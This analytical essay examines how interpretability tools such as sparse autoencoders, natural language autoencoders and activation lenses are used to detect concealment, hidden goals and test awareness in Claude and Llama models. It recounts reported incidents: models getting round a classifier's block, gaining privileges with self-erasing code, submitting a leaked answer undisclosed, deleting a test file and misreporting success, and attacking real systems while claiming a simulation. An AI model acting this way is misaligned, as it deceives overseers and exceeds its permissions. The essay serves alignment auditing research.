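The Llama release included 3,573 prompts, each with one answer that conceals the goal and one that confesses it. James Hoffend, an independent researcher, compared the two sets of answers using the Goodfire SAE, then summarised and extended the comparison in a forum post, *When Are Concealment Features Learned?* For each answer, Hoffend averaged the model's activations at layer 50 and converted the average into 65,536 feature strengths. With that many features, chance would produce thousands of apparent differences at the usual 5% threshold, so Hoffend divided the threshold by the number of features. At this stricter threshold, 43 features were significantly more active on the concealing answers.

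The two sets of answers differ in much more than concealment. Sheshadri and colleagues produced the concealing answers by instructing the model to lie about its behaviour, never to mention reward models or studies of AI, and to present its quirks as harmless. The confessing answers discuss those subjects. A feature could therefore separate the two sets by responding to vocabulary, topic or tone rather than concealment.

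Hoffend's descriptions of the features support the same conclusion. One feature responds to stock phrases in which an assistant describes itself, and another responds to text in which the assistant praises or validates the user before changing the subject. An assistant with nothing to hide could easily write either. Hoffend also ran each answer through the model without the question that had prompted it, so the model processed evasive text without the situation that made it evasive.

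The follow-up analysis measured some of these features after each stage of training. The figures are the average activation on concealing answers minus the average on confessing ones:

| Feature | After reading the documents | After learning to exploit biases | After learning to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praise and validation | 0.000 | −0.005 | 0.040 |
| Stock self-description | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |
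| Unlabelled feature 33404 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.017 |

Hoffend concludes that the model learned to deflect questions in the last stage of training, and suggests that feature 33404 may have been an earlier, cruder signal to hide something. The first conclusion is plausible, but the last stage trained the model to prefer these answers, so the features may have become more active because the model had learned to produce such phrases, whatever its reason. The suggestion about feature 33404 is harder to accept, because the feature separated the answers best when the model had only read the documents. At that stage, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, questioning could still get the model to confess.

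The tests also treated paired answers as if they were unrelated, and averaging activations before applying the SAE can blur features that are active on only a few tokens. Hoffend acknowledges both problems. A better comparison would include confessions that begin with praise and stock phrases, and concealing answers that avoid them.

Hoffend also tested whether the model gives reward models special treatment, as its supposed goal implies. Some prompts stated that reward models preferred a certain feature of an answer, such as bullet points, and others attributed the preference to peer reviewers or general readers. The model complied in 80.0% of answers for reward models, 80.0% for peer reviewers and 78.4% for general readers, with 750 answers per group. However, the scoring was very loose. For example, any answer containing the digits "18" counted as mentioning a historical figure. The test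 also had no condition without a stated preference, so many of the answers might have counted as compliant anyway.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran a similar test and found that the Llama model favoured reward models only slightly, with a wide margin of error, but in the Haiku model the gap between reward models and other judges grew by 11 percentage points over training. The Llama model may therefore have a weaker general aim than the model it copies. If so, differences between its answers would be less reliable evidence of an aim.

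### What auditors gain from knowing there is something to find

Auditors in an auditing game have a large advantage because they can guess that the model has something wrong with it. They will keep searching if they find nothing, and they have good reason to pursue an odd feature. With an ordinary model, an auditor doesn't know when to stop, and most odd features won't reveal a problem.

Suppose an audit finds a suspicious feature in 80% of models with a hidden goal and in 40% of models without one. If only 1% of models have a hidden goal, finding such a feature raises the probability that a model has one from 1% to about 2%. If every model in an auditing game has a hidden goal, every such finding comes from a model that has one, so the game can't measure the 40% false positive rate.

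Much of the later work still has this limitation. Anthropic's AuditBench is a collection of 56 models in which researchers planted hidden behaviours. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes AI agents that investigate models with planted behaviours, including the model from the original audit. These tests are good for comparing tools because the right answer is known, but they don't show how often a tool would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none.

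The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging contest included honest models, and its investigators misjudged most of the models. Anthropic has also run a blind audit of five models, three that had learned to sabotage its internal work and two ordinary ones. An auditor working with an AI agent had to decide which were saboteurs. The saboteurs had no training in hiding what they did, so the task was easier than finding a model that conceals its goal.

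Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method would very probably miss important problems. They say that finding no problems should only slightly lower anyone's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous.

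## Feature readings of real misbehaviour by Claude models

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes misbehaviour that came up during training and while the company's own staff were using the model. Anthropic limited the model to a small group of partners because it was so good at hacking. Nobody had planted the misbehaviour, so researchers didn't have a known correct answer as they do in an auditing game. They examined the model's features partly to find out why it had misbehaved.

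The researchers trained an SAE on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, using a snapshot from *post-training*, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They studied several early versions of the model, so the episodes below may not be typical of the version that partners received. Anthropic believes that reckless actions are much rarer and milder in the final version, and has not seen that version cover up wrongdoing. If the researchers used the same SAE throughout, some readings come from an SAE trained on a slightly different version of the model, which could make them less accurate.

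### Watching features during training

Anthropic used features to search post-training transcripts for signs of trouble, and had never done this on such a scale before. The procedure had four steps:

1. An automated system built pairs of contrasting examples for each concept on a list chosen in advance, and used them to find matching features. The list included deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, evaluation awareness and *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. The researchers added features they had noticed in individual transcripts.
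2. They regularly sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest activation in each one. They flagged a transcript if this value was in the 99th percentile relative to a calibration set.
3. A system based on Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. It removed clusters in which the feature was active for uninteresting reasons, for example because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction about a character who acts that way.
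4. The researchers filtered the remaining clusters for notable or worrying behaviour and read the most worrying ones themselves.

DeLeeuw and colleagues chose features by searching the labels for "deception". Choosing them by contrasting examples is safer because it checks that a feature responds to something relevant. It can still select features that respond to a word or a topic, which is presumably why the third step was necessary.

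A flag alone is weak evidence of misconduct, because the percentile threshold means that any feature, whatever it represents, will flag about 1% of transcripts that resemble the calibration set. Anthropic doesn't report what share of the flagged transcripts were worrying, so nobody outside the company can calculate the method's precision.

The last step also limits what the method can find. If a concealment feature were highly active while the model wrote an innocent-looking contract summary, the filter for worrying behaviour would probably discard the transcript.

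Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that it found this way, but it never used feature activations as a direct training signal. If training had penalised the model whenever a deception feature was active, the model could have avoided the penalty by deceiving less, or by representing deception in a way the feature didn't detect. The feature would have been less active in both cases, so the researchers could no longer have used it to tell them apart. Fixing a faulty task is much less likely to make the features unreliable, because the model's reward doesn't depend on them.

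Anthropic published three transcripts that the method flagged. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a file system for information about how its work would be scored, and eventually found it. In another, the model decided that the tools for a browser task were inadequate and opened a different program to run commands directly. Features for "snooping and stealthy investigation" and "security bypass" were active as it considered and carried out this plan. A reader would have objected to both actions without knowing about the features, which were useful for finding these transcripts among a great many others.

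The third example is more doubtful. The task involved deleting files, but because of a bug the model had no deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered this. The solution was valid, but Anthropic worried that rewarding it could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally binding. One label is weak evidence for that concern, because the feature may respond to any workaround, or to the prospect of destroying a file's contents. Measuring the feature on workarounds that the user has allowed would test this. The flag was still useful because it drew attention to a faulty training task.

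### The search for credentials

In the transcript that Anthropic later used for its steering experiment on the "unsafe and risky code" feature, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the fix with a digital signature. The model did not have the signing credentials and said so. The user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the machine for credentials and finally tried to extract them from the memory of a running program.

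A feature for security risks and data leaks became active when the model first inspected the running programs and grew stronger during the memory search. The unsafe-code feature was active now and then throughout and peaked when the model proposed reading the program's memory. The activation verbalizer gave similar descriptions, including one that called the attempt a "longshot" and "risky". Anthropic concluded that the model was aware that its actions might be unsafe or cross a boundary, but found no clear evidence that the model knew they were wrong.

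Even this cautious conclusion is uncertain, because the features may have represented the code rather than the model's view of its own position. Code that takes secrets out of memory is security-sensitive no matter who runs it, and an engineer with full permission to test for leaks would write something similar. Replaying the transcript with explicit permission to search would help distinguish the two explanations, because a feature that represents crossing a boundary should become less active, while one that represents dangerous code should not.

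Anthropic also asked why the model went ahead. After errors, features for persisting after failure, changing approach and using a fallback method were active. Another feature, which responds to phrases like "jackpot", activated more strongly as the model made partial progress. Anthropic speculates that the model's desire to achieve the user's goal outweighed its assessment of the risk. But a log full of failed attempts could activate a persistence feature in any model that read it. Also, none of these features shows the model weighing the goal against the risk.

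Another experiment suggests that haste may be part of the answer. Anthropic collected real transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool, in which the model had taken destructive actions without permission, such as deleting files the user wanted to keep. The researchers cut each transcript just before the destructive step and generated new continuations while steering the model. Steering with directions for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Directions for frustration, paranoia, perfectionism, caution and analytical thinking had the opposite effect. Even without steering, the positive directions were on average more active before a destructive action than before a harmless pause for thought.

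Anthropic derived these emotion and personality directions from contrasting texts instead of from its SAE. If the result also applies to the credential search, the most important factor may have been whether the model reasoned before acting. A team that monitored only features labelled as theft or danger would have missed that.

The researchers were less able to explain how training had changed the model's behaviour. They cut transcripts off just before some misconduct and replayed them with both the final model and the version from before post-training. The final model cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often, but deception and destructive actions were slightly less common. However, a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training, and its steering effect did not clearly correlate with the change in its activation. A monitor that works early in training may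 therefore need checking again later. For some of the behavioural changes, a plain text search of the training data found examples that had rewarded very similar behaviour.

### The workaround to a blocked permission

In another session, the model tried to write a script containing a setting that would have turned off permission checks. A safety classifier, a separate system that screens such actions, blocked it. The model agreed that the block was appropriate. It then planned a version that omitted the setting but let the user add it when launching the script, with a comment explaining how. The classifier caught this too, and the model wrote a script with neither the setting nor the workaround.

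One "policy violation" feature was active when the model first wrote the setting and again when it accepted the block. As the model wrote the explanatory comment, features for evasion and secrecy were active, as was a second policy violation feature, though the comment mentioned none of these things. According to the activation verbalizer, the model thought its workaround was legitimate and that leaving the setting to the user was "the right call". Anthropic concluded that the features indicated that the model was getting round a check, "but not that it thinks circumvention is wrong".

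The evidence for the first half of that sentence is fairly good. The wording of the comment can't explain the activations, but the earlier conversation might, because it already contained a block, the reason for it, and a setting whose name marks it as dangerous. The transcript allows a comparison, since the model wrote a clean script after the second block. If the evasion features were inactive while it wrote that script, they were probably responding to the workaround itself, but if they stayed active, they may only have been responding to the dispute with the classifier.

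The comment told the user exactly what to add and when, so the model was hiding nothing from the user, though someone could easily have taken the secrecy features as a sign of deception. The model may have been trying to get something past the classifier, but the comment was part of the script that the classifier was checking.

The second half of Anthropic's sentence could mean either that the features don't show the model thought the workaround was wrong, or that the model saw nothing wrong with it. The first reading is true, but the features don't show that the model thought the workaround was acceptable either, because a feature for circumvention would presumably be active in both cases. Anthropic relies on the verbalizer to support the second reading, and the verbalizer can invent details. Its descriptions come from the moment of the first block, while the evasion and secrecy features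 were active later, when the model wrote the comment.

The guilt feature from the emptied files might help settle this. If it reliably became active when the model did things it elsewhere calls wrong, finding it inactive during the workaround would count in the model's favour. Anthropic doesn't report whether it was active then. A model can intend to get round a check without believing that this is wrong, so the features could correctly show what it was trying to do without showing whether it saw a problem.

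### The change that erased itself

Two further transcripts worried Anthropic more, because the model seemed to cover up what it had done. In the first, it needed to edit files it had no permission to change. After a long search, it found that it could gain the access it lacked by adding code to a configuration file, because that code would run with higher privileges than its own. It designed the code to delete itself after running, and explained in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean.

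Features for backdoors, vulnerabilities and malware were active while the model planned the change, which it described as "sneaky". A feature for concealed or deceptive actions was active when it wrote the line that would trigger the code, and features for strategic manipulation were active as it ran the clean-up commands. The verbalizer described the last step as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic interpreted the self-removal as effectively a cover-up, although it acknowledged that the stated reason was technically plausible.

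Of the four episodes, this one comes closest to what people hope features can do, because the model gave an innocent reason for an action and its activations suggested another. But code that gains extra privileges, runs once and deletes itself is also what malware usually looks like. A model trained on a lot of text about malware would probably represent the resemblance even if it made the code delete itself only to keep the file tidy. The verbalizer doesn't independently confirm the motive, because it reads activations from the same model at the same moments. If those activations contain "this looks like malware hiding its tracks", both methods will show it, whether it describes the model's motive or the appearance of the code.

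To separate the two motives, the researchers could replay the transcript after telling the model that the system keeps a permanent record of every change. Removing the code would still tidy the file but would no longer hide anything, so a model that wanted only a clean comparison should remove it as often as before. They could also suppress the concealment features and see whether the self-removal disappeared while the rest of the plan stayed the same. Anthropic describes no such test for this transcript. The word "sneaky" is arguably as strong a sign of the model's attitude as any of the features.

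### The leaked answer

In the second cover-up, the instructions told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While debugging something else, the model wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. Without disclosing this, it submitted the leaked figure as its own estimate and gave it a wider confidence interval than it needed, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

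No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the leak was an accident. After the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became highly active. A "point of no return" feature was active when the model noted that it had the data. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active while the model chose the confidence interval.

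The concealment is clear mostly because the model wrote down its reason. The inference that the leak was an accident depends much more on the features. An inactive feature is often weak evidence, so it matters whether these features would have been active during a deliberate search. Two observations suggest they would have been. The cheating features became active soon afterwards in the same transcript, so the dictionary contained the concept and could detect it in this setting. And in one of the monitoring examples, "strategic manipulation" was active while the model was still searching for the scoring files.

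Neither reason is decisive. The cheating features may respond to having a forbidden answer, which the model didn't yet have when it wrote the search. The monitoring example comes from a biased sample, because Anthropic found that transcript through the active feature. If the model made other deliberate searches while that feature was inactive, the method would have missed them unless it flagged them through another feature.

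The researchers could get better evidence by restarting the model many times from just before the search and telling it in half of the runs that the forbidden records no longer contained the answer. If the broad search was equally common in both conditions, the answer was probably not the reason for it. An accident is still the likelier explanation, mainly because overly broad searches are an ordinary programming mistake.

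Anthropic's second conclusion from this transcript fits awkwardly with the first. When the model reasoned that its access had been unintentional, features for rationalising theft and for "just following orders" were active. Anthropic thought this suggested that the model regarded the explanation as a somewhat disingenuous excuse. But if the leak was an accident, the explanation was true. The two conclusions could both be right if the model got the answer by accident but was making excuses for using it. A simpler possibility is that the theft feature would be active on any text in which someone keeps something and says they never meant to take it, even sincerely, because such text sounds like rationalising a theft.

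### Whether the models believed they were in a simulation

The next major investigation examined the models' beliefs as well as their intent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during security exercises. In such an exercise, a model has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected.

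In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. The repository removed it within an hour, but fifteen outside machines had already installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those machines to enter a security company's database. Throughout, it kept writing that its surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, had accepted this explanation. By September, Anthropic thought the model had been biased towards concluding that it was in a simulation, and regretted making strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said.

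The activation evidence came mainly from two tools other than SAEs. One was the verbalizer of a natural language autoencoder. The other was the *template lens*, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a particular word in a large body of text. Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos 5 privately doubted what it was writing, and reported three results:

- In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the template lens showed raised levels for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. The sentences themselves contained no such hedging.
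- Of 234 actions for which the model explicitly called the environment simulated, 44 (19%) had a description from the verbalizer indicating that something was real, with no such language in the surrounding text.
- When the researchers interrupted the model with questions, 103 of 2,430 answers that called its actions harmless (4%) gave a consistent signal of rationalisation. For example, one description read "building a justification for continuing".

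Anthropic considers these results inconclusive on their own and only weak evidence that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its beliefs. It also gives an innocent explanation for the third result. The model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated, and would probably have continued afterwards, so "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe the text.

The second result has a similar weakness. The web pages were real, so the verbalizer could accurately describe them as "real" even if the model had drawn no conclusion about where it was. For example, when the model was filling in what it called a simulated payment form, the verbalizer described a "real" checkout page that had loaded. This might mean that the model recognised a genuine business, or only that the page worked. To tell whether 19% is high, we would need to know how often the verbalizer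 writes "real" about convincing pages in a simulated environment. The first two results also suggest different states of mind, since the template lens points to uncertainty and the verbalizer to recognition.

An unreleased research model in another of the incidents was asked whether it would continue if it knew for certain that its target was real. It said no in 225 of 300 answers, but carried on with the task anyway in 210 of those. Ten of the 210 gave a consistent signal of rationalisation. Anthropic found no such signal in a comparison group of answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped.

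At a rate of 10 in 210, a group of about 60 answers would have a 5% chance of containing no signals, and Anthropic doesn't say how many answers it checked. The comparison also can't rule out the innocent reading. An answer in which the model stops contains no argument for continuing, so a tool that only described the text would also find nothing. In the research model's original run, the verbalizer's clearest signal came after the model had established that its internet access was real, while it was constructing reasons to continue. Anthropic found no other sign that this model was hiding doubts.

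### What changing the evidence showed

Anthropic got clearer results by editing the transcripts and letting the models continue from the same point:

| Model | What Anthropic added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of runs instead of about 11%, but acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs either way |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A line stating that the machine was live on the public internet | It never uploaded the package by the original route |
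| Research model | A thought stating that the environment was real | It stopped in 100% of runs, compared with 5.5% without any edit |
| Research model | A thought stating that the environment was simulated | It stopped in 0% of runs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A record showing an established business | It acted against the target in about 67% of runs instead of 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | It acted against the target in about 23% of runs |

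In these experiments, Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, responded to evidence about permission but hardly at all to evidence that the company was real. Moderate evidence of a real system changed what Mythos 5 wrote but not what it did. Only an unambiguous statement stopped the upload, and even then Mythos 5 looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of runs. The edited transcripts still contained the model's earlier misconduct, which may have made it more likely to keep misbehaving.

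Another comparison suggests that Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic showed each result from the incident separately to fresh copies of the model, which judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled such evidence as real only three times, or after about 1% of its actions. The activation results are consistent with this, but they don't establish whether the model knew it was online and suppressed the thought, or whether its earlier conclusion had distorted how it read everything that followed. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning.

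The incident also shows why a team might want evidence from activations. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads transcripts after the fact, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about 50%. A monitor that read activations might not make this mistake. But the "real" signal appeared in only a fifth of the actions where the model claimed to be in a simulation, and nobody has reported how often it would cause a false alarm.

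METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff. It appears not to have published its findings by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October, assesses a different document, Anthropic's August risk report, and relies on that report alone.

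### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

Mythos 5 also attacked outsiders during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given the models it was testing internet access. UK AISI ran one security challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

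In August, the researchers were still unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real and how far it had thought it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published on October 23, returned to the nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs in which it had taken unsanctioned actions.

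On the same day, UK AISI published its own investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recreated the test in simulation, examined the model's actions and reasoning, and asked it directly about the people it was targeting. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that these people were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar behaviour in models from other companies, but it was especially prominent in Mythos 5.

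Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model states in its reasoning that the situation is simulated. Their result also limits what activation evidence of a hidden belief can explain. If Mythos 5 will attack even after stating that real people would be harmed, finding in its activations an unstated belief that the situation is real would show that its reasoning was unreliable, but wouldn't explain why it attacked.

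## Comparing features with other ways of reading activations

In its September 2026 investigation of four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic relied less on SAE features than on other tools, including written descriptions of activations. Descriptions are easier to use. A feature has one label, written in advance, while a description can combine ideas, such as a worry about losing marks for deleting a test. But a description can include things that are not in the activation.

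### How a natural language autoencoder works

Like an SAE, a natural language autoencoder (NLA) compresses an activation and then tries to rebuild it, but the compressed form is a few short paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built theirs from two copies of the model they wanted to study:

1. The activation verbalizer gets a prompt that asks it to describe a vector. At one position in the prompt, the researchers insert the activation in place of a token's usual list of numbers. The verbalizer then writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
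2. The *reconstructor* keeps only the layers up to the one that the activation came from. It reads the description, without access to the activation, and produces a list of numbers.
3. The researchers compare this list with the original activation. They adjust the reconstructor to bring the two closer, and use reinforcement learning to favour descriptions that lead to a close match.

Write h for the activation, z for the description and R(z) for the reconstruction. Both copies learn to reduce the average squared error

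L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always produced h̄ would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require a description to be true, or even readable. The two copies could learn a private code, and some early runs produced garbled text while FVE kept rising. The researchers now start by training both copies on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. To check for hidden codes, they paraphrased the finished descriptions, reordered their points or translated them into French. These changes lowered FVE only slightly, so most of the information is evidently in the ordinary meaning of the words.

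The summaries could bias readings of intent. The researchers produced the summaries by asking Opus 4.5 what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each passage. The verbalizer therefore learned its task from one model's guesses about another model's thoughts, and the researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

### What the descriptions have revealed

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian even at tokens before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then suspected faulty training data, and found examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. An investigator might have found the same clue with an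 SAE, but only by noticing one "Russian" feature among the hundreds active at a token.

Another case shows how a mention of deception can mislead. The researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, despite instructions to report results accurately. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model was registering the mismatch rather than planning to deceive. An attribution graph supported this conclusion by showing that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool, and that this earlier answer had more influence than the tool's. A monitor that only counted mentions of deception would have missed their timing.

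Descriptions can also be used for steering. In one experiment, a user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took the description of the model's activation at one token in the formula and changed "reward" to "penalty". They reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activation at that token. Odd answers became much more common, and steering with random directions had less effect. This is good evidence that the model's unspoken view of the reward influenced its answer. However, the behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, and the researchers apparently couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

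### Auditing with and without descriptions

The same team had an AI agent investigate the Haiku model that Anthropic had trained to exploit reward-model biases. To succeed, the agent had to show that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. In earlier tests, agents could do this with an SAE trained on the invented documents about the biases, but not with one trained on other text. This time, the team trained an SAE and an NLA only on general text.

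According to Anthropic, agents with the NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the model's training data. Agents without the NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE revealed features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of a reward-model bias. At 13% per attempt, ten independent attempts would have about a 75% chance of at least one success, though an auditor would have to recognise which report was right.

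The advantage had limits. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of biases that agents found. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which included the invented documents, a plain text search worked well and the NLA gave no further benefit. The researchers had revised their grading rules to give more credit for evidence from a model's internals, which was reasonable but probably raised the NLA's score.

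It is also unclear whether the successful descriptions came from the activations. The verbalizer started as a copy of the Haiku model, so it had learned the invented documents too. Given an activation from a recipe with needless chocolate, it might have recalled the documents even if the activation contained no trace of them. This matters little to an auditor who only needs a clue, but a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the goal was active at that token. Repeating the audit with a verbalizer built from an ordinary Haiku model would help show whether the descriptions depended on such recall.

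### Invented details

Verbalizers often produce false claims about the text they are describing. For a passage about Korean historical records, one produced a false claim that the text referred to a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to check such claims against the original text. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and most false claims were at least related to the subject. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant as training continued.

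True claims are more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, and deleting them from a description worsens the reconstruction more. However, false claims can also recur, because neighbouring activations share much of the same context and a verbalizer can repeat the same mistake. The effect of deleting a claim is too noisy to settle individual cases.

The researchers could run these checks because they had the text, but nobody has a transcript of the model's thoughts to compare with a claim such as "the model wants to avoid suspicion". If claims about thoughts follow the same pattern, a verbalizer will tend to get the theme right and the specifics wrong. This is a problem for reading intent, because a verbalizer could be right that a passage involves concealment but wrong that the model intends to conceal something from the user.

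Compute also limits how teams can use NLAs. Writing hundreds of tokens about each activation makes it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, or to monitor a whole training run. SAE features and linear probes take much less compute, so a team can use them to select transcripts and run the verbalizer only on the few it investigates closely.

### Activation oracles

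An activation oracle answers a question about an activation, such as whether the model believes it is being tested. Karvonen and colleagues train theirs on examples with known answers, whereas an NLA needs no labelled examples. Investigators can ask an oracle about exactly what they want to know, which an NLA's description might never mention. But the oracle can produce a plausible answer from the question instead of the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles on a single, narrow set of questions and found that simple rewording could shift the oracles' scores by about 10%. Given an activation from a request about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. Better training might reduce such errors, but an NLA's unprompted mention of concealment would still be stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes"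 to the question "Is the model concealing something?"

### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens* translates an activation into a ranked list of words. It comes from an Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activation would alter the model's final layer at the same token and at later ones. They average the result over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J, and apply it to an activation h as follows:

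lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J h))

Here norm is the model's rescaling step, W_U is the matrix that converts the final layer's output into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The top words on the list are those the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from how the model uses the activation in one context.

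The lens needs no dictionary or labelling model, because each direction comes with its own word. It produced "secretly" and "trick" in a model disposed to write malicious code, and "reward" and "bias" in one trained to appease reward models. But it only covers concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The October 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes an improved version that fits separate matrices to clusters of similar activations and largely discards the clusters that give poor results. An investigator can't learn from either version whose secrecy "secretly" refers to. Both can also miss an aim that affects the model's actions without making it more likely to write any particular word.

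### A deleted test file

Anthropic compared several tools on Claude Mythos Preview, and their results sometimes differed. In one training task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke a sixth test, so the model deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported that all five target tests passed, without mentioning the deletion.

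The model never mentioned grading in its text, but the descriptions for about 10% of the tokens referred to a grader. One description, from just after the deletion, included a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". An SAE feature for self-aware rule breaking was active during the deletion, which supports part of this account, but Anthropic found no active feature for awareness of a grader.

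Anthropic trusts the descriptions here because they mentioned grading at so many tokens, and suspects that its SAE was too small to learn the feature. This is plausible because in the Haiku audit, the NLA described a real concept that the dictionary lacked. But according to the system prompt, most of the model's reward would come from making the failing tests pass. Activations would probably carry that information through the whole task, and a verbalizer could easily have added the worry about a penalty. To test this, the researchers could replay the task without the sentence about rewards. They could also train a linear probe on other tasks with and without a grader, since a probe can work even if the SAE hasn't learned the concept.

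Even if the model was representing a grader, this might not be why it deleted the file. Anthropic didn't test whether the representation affected what the model did.

### Measuring evaluation awareness

Anthropic also used the verbalizer to estimate how often Mythos Preview recognised its automated safety audits as tests. The researchers removed transcripts in which the scenario mentioned testing, and read the activation at the colon after "Assistant", just before each of the model's replies. They classified 7.6% of turns as showing awareness of a test, 9.4% as ambiguous and 83.0% as showing no awareness. In most of the turns classified as showing awareness, the model didn't mention it.

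As a control, the researchers examined about 2,700 turns from ordinary coding work inside the company. Seven, or roughly 0.3%, showed signs of awareness. This is far below the rate in the audits, but the audits involved shutdowns, unethical instructions and other high-stakes situations that are rare in ordinary coding. Anthropic notes that the false-alarm rate could be higher in real high-stakes work. A fairer control would use real conversations with stakes as high as those in the audits.

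The earlier study of Opus 4.6 included real user traffic flagged for harmful content or jailbreaks, and the measured awareness stayed low. The study gives higher figures for some tests, such as 26% on a popular coding benchmark, but these are not comparable with the 7.6% because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. If the tokens were independent, a rate of only 0.6% per token would produce a rate of 26% per transcript.

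They also rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more like ordinary requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several differences were within the margin of error. We would expect this if the descriptions track the model's belief that it is in a test. But rewriting a multiple-choice question as a chatty message also changes its format, and some of the descriptions counted as aware only noted that a question resembled a known benchmark, which a model can recognise without concluding that someone is testing it.

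The verbalizer can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In a test that gave Opus 4.6 a chance to blackmail an engineer, the model mentioned being tested more often than the verbalizer's descriptions did. The 50 sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the model's statement didn't mention a test.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a linear probe by subtracting activations on ordinary prompts from activations on versions containing a statement that they were tests. The probe was noisy and correlated only weakly with the descriptions. Anthropic then presented four transcripts that were flagged by the descriptions and ranked in the probe's top 5%. In one of them, the model refused to help buy enriched uranium on a fictional darknet market.

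Choosing examples this way makes the agreement look stronger than it is. If the verbalizer flags 76 of 1,000 turns, about four of those would be in the probe's top 5% by chance, even if the two methods were unrelated. Readers can't judge whether the agreement is meaningful without knowing how far the overlap exceeded chance, and Anthropic reports only that the correlation was weak.

### When agreement is corroboration

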